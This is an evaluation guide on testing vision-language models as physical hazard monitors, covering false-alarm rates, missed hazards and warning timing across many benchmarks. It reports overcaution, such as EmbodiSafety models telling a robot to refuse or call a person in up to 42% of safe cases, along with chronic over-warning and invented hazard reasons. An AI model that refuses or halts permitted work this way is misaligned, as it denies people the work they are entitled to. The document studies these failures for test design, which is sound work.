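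Performance also depends on the library. For about 10% of the hazards in the test, none of the five retrieved images showed the same type of hazard. The hallucination rate in those cases was 26.3%, compared with 3.8% when the search succeeded. Orooje and colleagues removed near-duplicates, but they drew the library and the test images from the same three public collections, so images from a new site with different machines and camera angles may match the library less often. The test images also contained an average of 1.6 hazards each, so the results provide little evidence of how the system would perform with a camera that shows safe conditions nearly all day.

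### Building a false-alarm test

A site needs to test a monitor on difficult safe clips to find its weaknesses and on ordinary footage to estimate how often it will raise false alarms in use. A monitor with a 31% false-alarm rate on VERI would not necessarily flag 31% of the warehouse's 576,000 daily windows, because most of those windows look nothing like an emergency. A low rate on footage of empty aisles is also little help in predicting how often the monitor will raise false alarms when a worker walks past a forklift.

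For the warehouse, the test material could include:

| Material | Example | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Safe look-alikes | A worker kneels to read a label, paired with a worker who has collapsed | Over-reading a harmless scene |
| Near misses | A forklift turns towards a worker, but a barrier separates them | Reacting to proximity or movement alone |
| Changes of position | The same aisle with no worker, a distant worker and a worker in the forklift's path | Reacting to objects that usually appear together |
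| Unusual scenes | An office chair stands in a storage bay | Treating the unusual as hazardous |
| Ordinary footage | A full week from every camera | False alarms per hour in normal work |

The safe clips need to contain the same objects as the hazardous ones. If workers appear beside forklifts only in the hazardous clips, a monitor can score well by detecting that combination. Editing software can produce matched scenes, but someone has to inspect them. Only 80 of the first 500 pairs Zhou generated passed a manual check. The rest failed mostly because the pasted workers were too small to identify.

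Near misses need particularly careful labelling, because an alarm can be correct even when nobody is hurt. The monitor should raise an alarm if a forklift stops a few centimetres from a worker, but it may not need to if the forklift is behind a solid barrier. The site should label each clip by whether it meets the written hazard definition. TouchSafeBench, the simulated benchmark of robot collisions, uses near misses to test for false alarms.

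Labelers will still disagree about some clips. The VERI team revised images until everyone agreed, and Indukuri and colleagues discarded images on which they could not agree. Both choices leave a benchmark with fewer ambiguous cases than a real site has. A site can keep the disputed clips in a separate group and report the results with and without them.

Ordinary footage should cover night shifts, cleaning, deliveries and maintenance. A week of footage from all 20 cameras provides 3,360 camera-hours, during which the warehouse's limit would allow 70 needless stops. A person has to review every alarm to confirm that it is false. The site should also decide how to count repeats, because a harmless scene that triggers alarms in 20 consecutive windows may cause one long stop or 20 separate messages.

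The test should record the model's stated reason as well as its verdict. For each false alarm, a reviewer can check whether the object or event given as the reason is visible, and then whether it meets the site's definition of a hazard. If it isn't visible, the model has misread or invented it. If it is visible but harmless, the model has inferred more danger than the scene shows or reacted to something unusual.

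The stated reasons for correct alarms need checking too, since a supervisor warned about the wrong hazard may look in the wrong place. In *PaSBench-Video*, roughly half of the well-timed warnings misidentified the risk. Even a plausible reason doesn't prove what caused the model's verdict. Matched scenes such as Zhou's are better evidence, because they show whether the answer changes when the detail that should decide it changes.

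*TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household hazards, offers another way to expose unsupported reasons. Some of its questions give the model four descriptions of a scene, only one of which matches the image. The others describe plausible hazards that the image doesn't show, so the model can't succeed just by choosing an answer that mentions danger. For free-text answers, 70% of the score depends on accuracy, with penalties for invented hazards.

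Human raters should score at least a sample of the explanations, because automatic grading can show a much larger improvement than people find. When Yu and colleagues compared a small Qwen model before and after extra training, its score rose 10.4 points with GPT-4o as the grader but only 2.4 points with human raters.

### Is over-warning worth the cost?

Indukuri and colleagues argue that false alarms are preferable to misses because misses are more likely to affect safety. If a missed hazard could kill someone and a false alarm wastes a few seconds, a cautious monitor should raise many false alarms. Choi and colleagues accept this argument for medical triage but say that home monitoring needs higher precision to keep users' trust.

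VERI's results can put numbers on the choice. GPT-4o flagged 18 more emergencies than InternVL3-8B, at the cost of 23 more false alarms. If a miss is even twice as bad as a false alarm, GPT-4o is the better choice on this benchmark. But half of VERI's images show emergencies. Suppose the warehouse has two hazard events and 1,000 safe look-alikes a day, and the models perform as they did on VERI:

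| | GPT-4o | InternVL3-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards flagged per day | 1.96 | 1.60 | 0.36 |
| False alarms per day | 540 | 310 | 230 |

GPT-4o would now raise about 640 extra false alarms for each extra hazard it caught. If each false alarm stopped a forklift for one minute, they would add up to almost 11 hours of lost time. Most people would accept that delay to prevent a death, but few of the hazards would have been fatal, and other protections would have stopped some of the rest. Both models would also far exceed the warehouse's limit of ten needless stops a day.

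The calculation assumes that someone or something responds to every alarm. If GPT-4o's alarms went to a supervisor, 540 false ones a day would average one every 2 minutes and 40 seconds, and people who receive that many tend to stop responding. If staff acted on all of InternVL3-8B's correct alarms but on fewer than about 82% of GPT-4o's, InternVL3-8B, which raises fewer alarms, would lead to more responses to real hazards despite its lower recall.

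False alarms can also use up resources that other people need. In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul responded to reports of fires that turned out to be fireplace videos on televisions. People made those mistakes, but a VLM that mistakes images on screens for real fires could repeat the error on every camera it monitors.

A buyer also cannot assume that a VLM will err on the side of caution. In the 60 image pairs from *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Qwen2.5-VL-32B missed 24 unsafe images and flagged only 8 safe ones. InternVL3-8B missed 39 and also flagged 8. Only Gemma-3-12B had more false alarms (22) than misses (15). A site that accepts false alarms to reduce misses needs to confirm that its model actually misses fewer hazards.

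False alarms are much easier to justify when the response is automatic, brief and harmless, such as a forklift slowing for a few seconds, than when a person has to investigate each one or when stopping creates a new danger. The warehouse could therefore allow more needless slowdowns than needless messages to the supervisor, and test the monitor against a separate limit for each.

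## Testing for missed hazards

A site that reviews only its monitor's alarms can estimate precision but not recall, because a missed hazard produces no alarm to review. To measure recall, the site needs footage in which the locations of the hazards are already known. Researchers have obtained such footage from robots with distance sensors, simulators that log every contact, and image generators.

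### Robots that came too close

Farooq and colleagues used sensors to label the frames of 25 recordings: 15 of a robot moving among people indoors, 3 of the TIAGo robot and 7 of a robot in outdoor crowds. The labels were based on distance readings and, for the first robot, a bumper. Only 1,419 of the 34,912 frames, about 4%, were unsafe, and 962 of those came from the three TIAGo recordings.

None of the three small open models recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames (about 15), even though the best reached 73% accuracy. Given 32 frames and no other data, Qwen2.5-VL identified 92% of the safe frames, 31% of the potentially unsafe ones and none of the unsafe ones. Adding the robot's speed and its distance to obstacles raised the share of potentially unsafe frames it identified to 50%, but this extra data did not make the models reliable on unsafe frames in any configuration.

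The 1.06% figure may exaggerate the problem, because it counts an unsafe frame as missed even if the model labelled it "potentially unsafe". An alarm that responded to both labels would catch those frames. However, a simple rule that checked the front laser reading would have caught every unsafe TIAGo frame, because a frame counted as unsafe when that laser measured less than 0.35 metres to an obstacle.

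Farooq and colleagues reply that a monitor is more useful if it warns of a danger before it arrives than if it recognises it afterwards. They suggest that blur or a blocked view may make the last frames before contact harder to classify, although they did not test this. To measure advance warning, they examined the 86 unsafe events in the recordings and counted the label "potentially unsafe" as a warning. They examined 24 configurations of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL, chosen before they saw the warning results. The best two warned before 84 of the 86 events.

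Most of those warnings came at the wrong time. The table shows four of the configurations under the most generous definition of an actionable warning, which counts a warning if it leaves the robot enough time to stop and at most five seconds to spare.

| Model and input | Frame accuracy | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames | 66% | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
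| InternVL, 6 frames | 54% | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 6 frames and robot data | 70% | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 frames and robot data | 73% | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

No configuration gave more than 19 actionable warnings. When Farooq and colleagues accepted only one extra second, the maximum fell to 9. With so few events, a difference of one or two between configurations means little.

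A monitor can warn before nearly every unsafe event by warning most of the time. In the table, the configuration with the fewest misses also had the lowest frame accuracy. Frequent unnecessary warnings would produce this pattern, but the event results can't show whether the configuration gave such warnings, because those results leave out warnings that weren't followed by an unsafe event.

Some of the early warnings may still have been useful. Each event has a single warning time, and if that is the time of the first "potentially unsafe" label, a model that kept warning right up to the event would be counted as warning too early. A continuous warning like this could help a robot that slows down for as long as the warning lasts, but not a supervisor who walked over when it began and found nothing wrong.

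### Collisions with people and furniture

Larger and newer models also miss many hazards. Wang and colleagues used TouchSafeBench to test GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model trained for spatial and physical reasoning in robotics. The researchers simulated a Spot robot, one metre long and half a metre wide, in a home with a walking person. The simulator recorded every contact, so the labels did not depend on human judgement.

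Each clip shows three moments in time. In one task, the model decides whether the robot is safe, hitting a person, or hitting the walls or furniture. In the other, it decides which of these collisions, if either, is about to happen. Each task has 450 clips, split equally among the three answers, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The best macro-F1 was 56% for recognising a collision and 51% for warning of one. A human expert who viewed the clips from all four cameras scored 74% and 75%. The averages below, taken across the models and types of input, show where the models went wrong:

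| Situation | Correct when recognising collisions | Correct when warning of them |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a person | 39% | 57% |
| Collision with the scene | 21% | 34% |
| Near miss with a person | 79% | 44% |
| Ordinary safe movement | 76% | 39% |

The models recognised collisions with the scene less often than they would have by guessing. The scoring explains a little of this. 22 of the 150 clips also showed contact with a person, and for those the models usually answered that there was a collision with a person, which counted as wrong. Leaving out these clips would raise the average to at most about 25%.

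In about half of the errors on imminent scene collisions, the models warned about the person instead. If any warning counts as a catch, they caught roughly two-thirds of these collisions. But they also warned in 56% of near misses, so a warning was weak evidence that a collision was coming.

The models' explanations suggest why they failed to detect contact with the scene. In one clip, a wall filled the view of the camera on the robot's gripper, but the model reasoned that the robot's body was behind the camera and therefore clear of the wall. In other clips, the model required visible overlap or damage as evidence of contact, but the cameras could not have shown either.

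#### Extra cameras and depth images

Wang and colleagues varied the viewpoint to test whether better views would help. The on-board views came from the robot's arm and the person's head. The full set added two cameras that showed the robot and the person from outside. They also tried an overhead map that showed only the layout and the paths of the robot and the person.

| Tested | View | Recognising collisions (macro-F1) | Warning of collisions (macro-F1) | Near misses flagged |
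|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | On-board | 51% | 41% | 77% |
| | All four cameras | 56% | 48% | 74% |
| | Map | 37% | 51% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On-board | 47% | 48% | 64% |
| | All four cameras | 51% | 49% | 70% |
| | Map | 39% | 50% | 28% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | On-board | 50% | 42% | 34% |
| | All four cameras | 46% | 41% | 34% |
| | Map | 24% | 40% | 6% |
| Human expert | On-board | 58% | 60% | 47% |
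| | All four cameras | 74% | 75% | 22% |

The outside cameras helped the two general-purpose models, but not Robotics-ER, recognise collisions. They helped the expert far more, but the expert saw the two sets of views in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The map greatly reduced false alarms because it showed where the robot and the person were heading, but it also removed most of the visual evidence of contact. With the map, Robotics-ER flagged only 6% of near misses, but its F1 for scene collisions fell to 9% on both tasks. A buyer who looked only at the false-alarm rate would have chosen a monitor that missed nearly all scene collisions.

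The cameras limited the expert as well as the models. With only the on-board views, the expert's F1 for recognising scene collisions was 34%, about the same as GPT-5.5's 35% and below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 42%. No on-board camera showed the whole robot, and light contact often left no visible sign. Another camera or a bumper could supply this missing evidence, which a better model could not recover.

Depth images, which show how far each point is from the camera, had mixed effects. GPT-5.5's score for recognising collisions fell from 51% to 38% when depth images replaced ordinary images, and stayed at 51% when the model received both. Colouring the depth images improved early warning for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3 to 5 points but reduced GPT-5.5's F1 for recognising scene collisions from 35% to 8%. A collision depends on distance from the robot's body rather than its camera, and the models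 had only a written description of the robot's size and camera position for converting between the two.

Changing the prompt did not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues tried three alternative prompts with GPT-5.5 on 120 clips per task. The largest gain was 3.3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

### Where misses arise

A monitor can miss a hazard because it misreads the image, or because it reads the image correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. Wang and colleagues found clear evidence of misreading when they tested GPT-5.5 on recordings of a real robot moving among people. The model had to decide from head-mounted camera footage whether the robot was within one metre of the person wearing the camera, and a motion-capture system measured the true distances.

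GPT-5.5 was right on 26 of 50 clips, no better than chance. Its verdict followed correctly from its own distance estimates in 49 of the 50, so nearly all its errors came from the estimates, which had a correlation of only 0.24 with the true distances. In six of the 20 frames where the robot was more than two metres away, the model put it within one metre. It did better at predicting an approach, getting 33 of 50 right, probably because those frames were further apart in time and showed the movement more clearly.

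#### Correct details, wrong verdict

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* documents the opposite failure, in which models miss hazards. The images in each of its 60 pairs differ only in a small region, such as a traffic light that has turned red or a crack in a helmet. The model receives the image with a request that is harmless by itself, such as "Can I cross now?", and has to combine the two to recognise the danger.

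Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B judged 78 unsafe images to be safe. In 61 of those cases, the model still correctly answered a direct question about the deciding detail, such as whether the light was red. Among newer models, Gemma-4-26B did so in 25 of its 32 misses and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 22 of 24.

The direct question tells the model where to look, so a right answer shows that the model can identify a red light when asked about it, but not that it took the light into account when judging safety. A model that always answered "yes" would also get some of these questions right. Requiring correct answers for both images in a pair reduces the 61 cases to 54. This deals with the problem of models that always answer "yes", but the question still tells the model where to look.

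The researchers also compared each model's internal activity for the safe and unsafe images while it judged safety. At the positions that represent the changed region, the hazards it missed had as large an effect as the hazards it caught. At the positions for the text after the image, where the verdict forms, missed hazards had only 9% to 20% of the effect of caught ones. This rose to 75% to 85% when the model answered the direct question instead. The relevant information was therefore present during the safety judgement, but little of it reached the verdict.

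Strengthening the link between the text and the most relevant parts of the image recovered 32 of 59 such misses. None of the alternatives, which included changing the alarm threshold, recovered more than 18. This correction requires access to the model's internals, so a site that rents a closed model over the internet could not apply it.

#### Text descriptions and images

*Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models find hazards from images and from text. The paper introduces LabHazVision, a set of 1,207 generated images of laboratories, about 37% of them hazardous. Each image has a matching scene graph, a structured text that lists the main objects, their condition and their relationships. For this comparison, the scene graphs left out any notes on which objects were inherently dangerous.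 The table gives F1 scores for seven models.

| Model | Image only | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Every model did better with the text than with the image, so lack of safety knowledge was not the main obstacle. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble extracting objects and their relationships from pixels. The text was also easier because it listed only the objects that mattered. A camera image contains dozens of irrelevant objects, and having to search among them may explain some of the gap.

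The two Gemini models appear to nearly close the gap, but the test may favour them. Chakraborty and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to decide which generated images matched their descriptions, and discarded the rest. That would tend to remove hazards that Gemini 3 Pro could not find. Some of the discarded images clearly showed the intended hazard, such as torn gloves.

Small models, which a site might want to run on its own cameras, missed far more hazards. On a held-out part of the dataset, three models with 0.8 to 2 billion parameters found 20% to 27% of the hazards. On 13 real photographs of hazards, each found one. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained the models to write out a scene graph before giving a verdict, and to focus on the relevant part of the image. After training, each found four to seven of the 13, with no false alarms on eight safe photographs. The test used few real photographs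 because staging laboratory accidents is dangerous, so it is only weak evidence that the training works outside generated images.

#### Hazardous videos and hazardous moments

A test that scores each video as a whole can hide missed hazards. Suppose a worker steps in front of a forklift eight seconds into a ten-second clip. If the monitor raises an alarm two seconds in because of a parked forklift, then stays silent, the video counts as a success even though the monitor raised a false alarm and missed the hazard.

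*EgoSafetyBench* (2026) labels every half second of video, which makes this error visible. Its 1,200 scenarios, filmed from a robot's point of view, include routine scenes, scenes that look suspicious but are safe, obvious hazards, and hazards that depend on context. The ten VLMs tested reliably recognised that a video contained a hazard, but often missed the moment when it occurred, especially when the danger depended on context.

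A third of the scenarios test how models respond to signs, stickers and labels in the scene. When these misdescribed the physical situation, every model did worse. Some missed more hazards, while others caught as many as before but intervened too often in safe scenes. Comparison with truthful signs showed that models that seemed to resist misleading text were often raising alarms indiscriminately. A site should therefore check that a monitor's verdict depends on the state of the equipment and not just on the notice attached to it.

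#### Blind spots in a safety layer

Placing a VLM between a robot's control model and its motors does not remove these weaknesses. In *HazardArena*, the safety layer can replace a dangerous action with a refusal, but only if the VLM recognises the danger. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, the results varied sharply by hazard:

| Hazard type | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
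| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Injury to people | 93% | 22% |
| Food contamination | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Damage to or loss of property | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 77% | 10% |

The extra layer of protection let through every property hazard, such as throwing away someone's valuables, even though its average recall of 77% might look acceptable.

The judge also relied heavily on the robot's written instruction. In a separate comparison, its recall was 83% with the image and the instruction, 92% with the instruction alone and 24% with the image alone. Some of the drop without the instruction was unavoidable, because the instruction often determines whether a scene is dangerous. For example, a phone beside a cooker becomes a hazard only when someone tells the robot to put it on the hob. A camera overlooking a warehouse aisle receives no instruction, so recall measured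 with instructions would be a poor guide to its performance.

### Designing a test for misses

#### Count events

Frame-level recall can be misleading when events differ in length. Suppose a test contains one 60-second hazard and nine two-second hazards. A monitor that flags all of the long event and none of the short ones catches 60 of 78 hazardous seconds, or 77%, but only one of the ten events. The short events may also be the most dangerous.

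The site has to define where one event ends and the next begins. In TouchSafeBench, a robot scraping along a wall can briefly lose contact and then touch it again. When Wang and colleagues merged contacts less than 5 frames apart, they counted 16,289 scene collisions. When they raised the threshold to 30 frames, they counted 8,428 in the same recordings. The site should fix this rule before the test, because a different rule could change the measured recall even if the monitor stayed the same.

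The test should define what counts as catching a hazard. An alarm should count only if it begins after the hazard becomes visible and before the event ends, and the test should record whether the alarm named the right hazard. The site can then report recall twice, once counting any alarm in that window and once counting only those that named the right hazard. The first figure may be enough for an automatic stop, but not for a message to a supervisor.

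#### Report each hazard separately

The warehouse has only about two real hazard events a day, so a week of footage would contain around 14 and might include none of the most serious kind. The site will need to create most of its test events by staging them or editing footage. *HazardArena* used a soft mannequin in place of a baby in its physical-robot trials. A warehouse could use one in place of a worker to keep people out of the aisle.

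Each hazard needs its own recall figure and its own contrastive pairs, so that the monitor can succeed only by responding to the detail that matters. The plan could start like this:

| Hazard | Unsafe clip | Safe twin | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in a forklift's path | A mannequin stands in the aisle ahead of a moving forklift | It stands behind a barrier | A rack hides everything but its legs |
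| Forklift about to hit a rack | The forks swing towards an upright | The forks pass with room to spare | A worker stands nearby in plain view |
| Leaning pallet | The top pallet tilts over a walkway | The same pallet sits level | Only the night lights are on |
| Missing safety vest | A worker has no vest | The same worker wears one | Glare from an open loading door |

The test includes a worker beside the rack to check whether the monitor still reports the forklift, because the models in TouchSafeBench often attributed collisions with the scene to the nearest person.

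Scoring by pair is stricter than scoring by clip. A pair counts as correct only if the monitor flags the unsafe clip and clears the safe one, so a monitor that always gives the same answer scores zero and random guessing scores 25%. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, InternVL3-8B got 15 of 60 pairs right, which is no better than guessing. Its underlying scores still ranked unsafe images above safe ones more often than not, so a site should save those scores as well as the answers.

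#### Include blocked views and poor light

A monitor that works in clear daylight may fail when a rack hides a worker's body or a lens is dirty. Blurred images lowered the recall of Orooje and colleagues' hazard checker. TouchSafeBench offers little evidence on this, because Wang and colleagues leave sensor disturbances to future work. A site can repeat the same staged event by day, at night, in glare and with part of the view blocked, then report recall separately for each condition, because an average could hide that the monitor misses every hazard at night.

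A poor view can cause false alarms too. In the real recordings, GPT-5.5 predicted a near-collision in 8 of 13 clips where the robot stayed far away. The robot was often out of view in such clips, and the prompt gave no instruction for that situation. If the model could also answer "cannot see clearly", it would not have to choose between safe and unsafe, and the site could treat a blocked camera as a fault.

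Repeating the test shows how consistent the monitor's answers are. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same clips and prompt three times, any two runs disagreed on about one clip in ten. A site cannot rely on a monitor to catch a hazard that it catches in only one run out of three.

For every event the monitor misses, someone who hasn't been told about the hazard should look at exactly the same frames. If that person recognises the hazard, the site can try a different prompt or model. If the person misses it too, the site probably needs to move the camera, add another or use a different kind of sensor.

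## Testing whether the warning comes in time

A monitor can recognise the hazard in every test image and still fail on a live camera, because the software may skip the frame that shows the danger or issue its warning after the harm has occurred. To find such failures, a site has to compare the time of each warning with the time the danger became visible and the last moment at which a person or machine could have acted.

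### Where time is lost

Most monitors pass only some of the camera's frames to the model. Suppose the software takes one frame every s seconds and a dangerous event lasts d seconds. If the event can start at any moment, the wait from its start to the next frame is equally likely to be anything between 0 and s. The event appears in a frame only if the wait is no longer than d, so:

chance of at least one frame = d / s, capped at 1

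If the software takes one frame per second, a hand that is inside a machine for 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in a frame. The monitor will miss at least 60% of such events, however good the model is.

A single frame also can't show movement. To get two frames of the event, the wait must be no longer than d − s, which gives a chance of d / s − 1, kept between 0 and 1. For the 0.4-second event:

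| Frames per second | Chance of at least one frame | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

HD-Guard, the household monitor described earlier, samples faster only after a frame looks doubtful, so it can miss a brief event that falls between frames at the slower rate.

Short windows cause a similar problem when they cut an event in two. If each window lasts L seconds and a new one starts every S seconds, an event of length d (no longer than L) fits inside a single window with probability (L − d) / S, capped at 1. With the warehouse's back-to-back 3-second windows, a one-second event has a (3 − 1) / 3 = 67% chance of staying whole. Otherwise, one window might show a forklift starting to turn and the next a worker already beside it. *PaSBench-Video* starts a new 3-second window every 0.3 seconds, which keeps every event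 of up to 2.7 seconds whole but requires ten times as many calls to the model.

Some hazards depend on events well before the current window. A cup that someone filled a minute ago may look the same from the side as an empty one. HD-Guard's larger model receives only the last two or three frames, and Pu and colleagues describe a hazard that it missed because the decisive cue appeared earlier. In *PaSBench-Video*, the model writes a short summary of the scene after each window and receives that summary with the next window. The summary leaves out the model's earlier decisions to warn or stay silent.

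A model may misjudge order and movement even when it has all the right frames. *STI-Bench* (2025) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o on quantities such as speed, displacement and trajectory, and found that all of its tasks were a significant challenge for them. A site can check for this weakness by playing the model a clip of a forklift approaching a worker, forwards and then in reverse. The frames are the same, but in the reversed clip the forklift moves away from the worker.

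Newer models seem better at recognising danger across a sequence of frames. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models 2 to 8 ordered frames of a robot at work and asked what the robot should do next. When the robot needed to refuse, ask a question, take precautions or call a person, GPT-6 Astra told it to carry on in 7% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3%. When the robot could safely carry on, GPT-6 Astra chose another response in 26% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42%. The researchers selected frames that showed the key events clearly and did not time the responses, so these results provide little evidence about warnings on a live feed.

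Latency comes on top of all this, because danger continues to develop while the model works on its answer.

### Well-timed warnings in PaSBench-Video

*PaSBench-Video* measures the timing of warnings in 481 videos of accidents and counts false alarms in 259 safe videos. The accidents come from driving (201 videos), daily life (201), industrial work (46) and healthcare (33). For each accident, annotators marked the first frame that justified a warning and the frame in which the accident began. The median gap was 3.0 seconds. In one video, an infant climbs the rail of a crib about 8 seconds before falling. In another, a car ahead brakes 1.5 seconds before a cyclist is struck.

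The researchers gave 13 models only past and current frames and scored their warnings with four measures, each stricter than the one before. Suppose a forklift becomes a visible danger at 10 seconds and hits a rack at 14, and a monitor warns at 4 seconds and again at 11. If a warning must come at least one second before the collision, the monitor passes *Any-Det*, which accepts a warning at any time up to 13 seconds. It also passes *Any-Hit*, which requires a warning between 10 and 13 seconds. But it fails *First-Hit*, which requires the first warning to fall in that period. *First-Act* also requires the first warning to name the right risk.

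Three of the models show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-Det | 94% | 80% | 35% |
| Any-Hit | 81% | 75% | 33% |
| First-Hit | 31% | 28% | 19% |
| First-Act | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| Safe videos with at least one warning | 83% | 47% | 27% |

The Any-Hit row, the Gemini 3 Flash column and Gemini 3.1 Pro's false-alarm rate combine the benchmark's separate results for each domain or video source. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best First-Act score of the 13 models, at 20.0%. It also warned in most of the safe videos, so the first row alone gives the misleading impression that it warned of nearly every accident in time.

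Across the 13 models, First-Act scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the share of safe videos flagged, which accounts for only about 41% of the variation in scores (0.64 squared). That is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that better detection always comes with more false alarms. Gemini 3 Flash matched Claude Opus 4.7 on First-Act while flagging far fewer safe videos. But it gave no timely warning for about two-thirds of the accidents, so it would be a poor choice where any warning is better than none.

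First-Act is also less certain than the three timing measures. The researchers checked whether warnings named the right risk using one annotator's labels for 50 sampled warnings from each of five models. Among 504 well-timed warnings that named the wrong risk, 37% named the wrong object of the right kind, such as a bus instead of a car, 34% named a different kind of object, and 11% attributed the risk to something like glare on the lens.

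#### Driving and daily life

Claude Opus 4.7 did much better on daily-life videos (homes and surveillance footage) than on driving videos. Its first warning was well timed in 41.3% of all daily-life accident videos and 12.4% of all driving accident videos. Among accidents from sources that also supplied safe videos, the figures were 56.2% and 6.2%. The model also flagged 23% of the safe daily-life videos and 82% of the safe driving videos.

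The researchers suggest that danger at home often looks unusual, such as open flames or a person appearing at 2:30 in the morning, whereas normal traffic looks much like traffic just before a crash. The difference in false alarms supports this. Claude Opus 4.7 gave an average of 38.9 warnings per safe driving video, or about a third of all windows.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap in First-Hit scores is that the home videos allow more time for a well-timed warning. The median time between the first sign of danger and the accident was 11.9 seconds in the home videos from one of the main sources and 2.5 seconds in the driving videos from the source used for the 6.2% figure. After subtracting the required one-second lead time, that leaves about 11 seconds in the home videos and 1.5 seconds in the driving videos when a first warning would count as well timed, so even random warnings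 would succeed more often in the home videos.

The industrial videos most resemble the warehouse, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 41% on First-Act on them. But an AI video generator produced all 46, and half last 5 seconds or less, which leaves little time for a premature warning before the danger appears. The benchmark has no safe industrial videos, so it doesn't measure how often the model would raise false alarms in safe industrial scenes.

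#### Why higher sensitivity led to premature warnings

Each of the 13 models gave a well-timed first warning in between 9% and 31% of accidents. The more sensitive models missed fewer accidents, but mostly because they warned before the danger was visible. In driving, 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first warnings came too early.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a monitor warns at random in 1% of windows, and a video has 33 windows before the danger appears, followed by 7 in which a warning would be well timed. The first warning is premature in 28% of such videos, well timed in 5%, and late or absent in 67%. If the monitor is made more sensitive, so that it warns in 4% of windows, the first warning is premature in 74%, well timed in 6%, and late or absent in 20%. Far fewer warnings are late or absent, but almost all of the extra first warnings are premature because the safe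 part of the video comes first and has more windows.

Claude Opus 4.7's warnings carried information about danger in daily-life videos. It warned in time or too early in 84% of accidents, but gave warnings in only 23% of safe videos. Some warnings counted as too early may also have been reasonable, because annotators chose the later time when they were unsure when a danger became visible.

The right measure depends on what the warning triggers. Any-Hit is a fair measure of recall when each warning briefly slows a forklift, provided the site also counts needless slowdowns. First-Hit is more relevant when warnings go to a supervisor, who may pay less attention after a false alarm.

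First warnings given after the danger became visible came a median of only 1.7 seconds before the accident, and 35% came less than one second before. More than half would be too late for the robot in the earlier stopping example, which needs 2.0 seconds.

The required lead time also strongly affects the score. The average First-Hit score in driving rose from 10% to 25% when any warning up to the moment of the accident counted. A site should recalculate published scores with its own lead time where the data allow it.

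In more recent tests, models also warned too early or not at all. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) tested video assistants on tasks that included accident warnings. General-purpose models tended to respond too early. MMDuet2 and JoyVL, which were trained to decide for themselves when to speak, missed 79% and 100%, respectively, of the periods in which they should have warned of an accident.

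### HomeSafe-Bench and a two-speed monitor

HomeSafe-Bench divides the development of a hazard into finer stages. Pu and colleagues marked when a household robot's action first headed towards danger, when harm became very likely (the point of no return), and when the impact occurred. They set the deadline for intervention at 0.2 seconds before the point of no return. The table shows when each monitor's warning came:

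| Phase | Time of the warning | GPT-5.1 | InternVL3.5-8B | HD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature | Before the action heads towards danger | 38% | 54% | 25% |
| Optimal | From then until the deadline | 14% | 22% | 15% |
| Suboptimal | Between the deadline and the point of no return | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Irreversible | Between the point of no return and the impact | 9% | 5% | 16% |
| Missed | After the impact or never | 29% | 9% | 32% |

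InternVL3.5-8B, the best open model, had the highest overall score, with 28.4 out of 100, compared with 24.9 for HD-Guard and 21.1 for GPT-5.1. This score gives most credit to warnings in the optimal phase. InternVL3.5-8B also gave a warning in 97% of clips, but all 438 clips contain a hazard, so a program that always warned would reach 100%. Pu and colleagues therefore use "false alarms" to mean premature warnings in hazardous clips, and we can't tell from these results how often any of the monitors would interrupt a robot that was working safely.

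The scoring may also overstate the performance of the stand-alone models. They received two seconds of video at a time and identified when in that clip the danger began. A model could see a cup hit the floor and then date its warning to a second earlier, which would be impossible on a live feed.

The boundaries between phases are uncertain too. Before agreeing on final labels, pairs of annotators differed by an average of 1.09 seconds on when the action first headed towards danger and 0.80 seconds on the point of no return. Pu and colleagues had 238 clips labelled again to settle the larger disagreements, but a warning half a second before the optimal phase is still hard to distinguish from one just inside it.

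#### The cost of waiting for an answer

HD-Guard's small model gives a yellow label, which calls the large model, whenever the robot is within 50 centimetres of an object, is holding something or is near a cooker. It gives a red label, which stops the robot, when contact is happening or is likely within half a second.

The small model alone scored about 18 overall, with an average latency of 3.07 seconds. Adding a slow model for difficult cases raised the score to 25 and the average latency to only 3.10 seconds. Qwen3-Omni, a larger model that worked alone, scored 19 and took 6.25 seconds.

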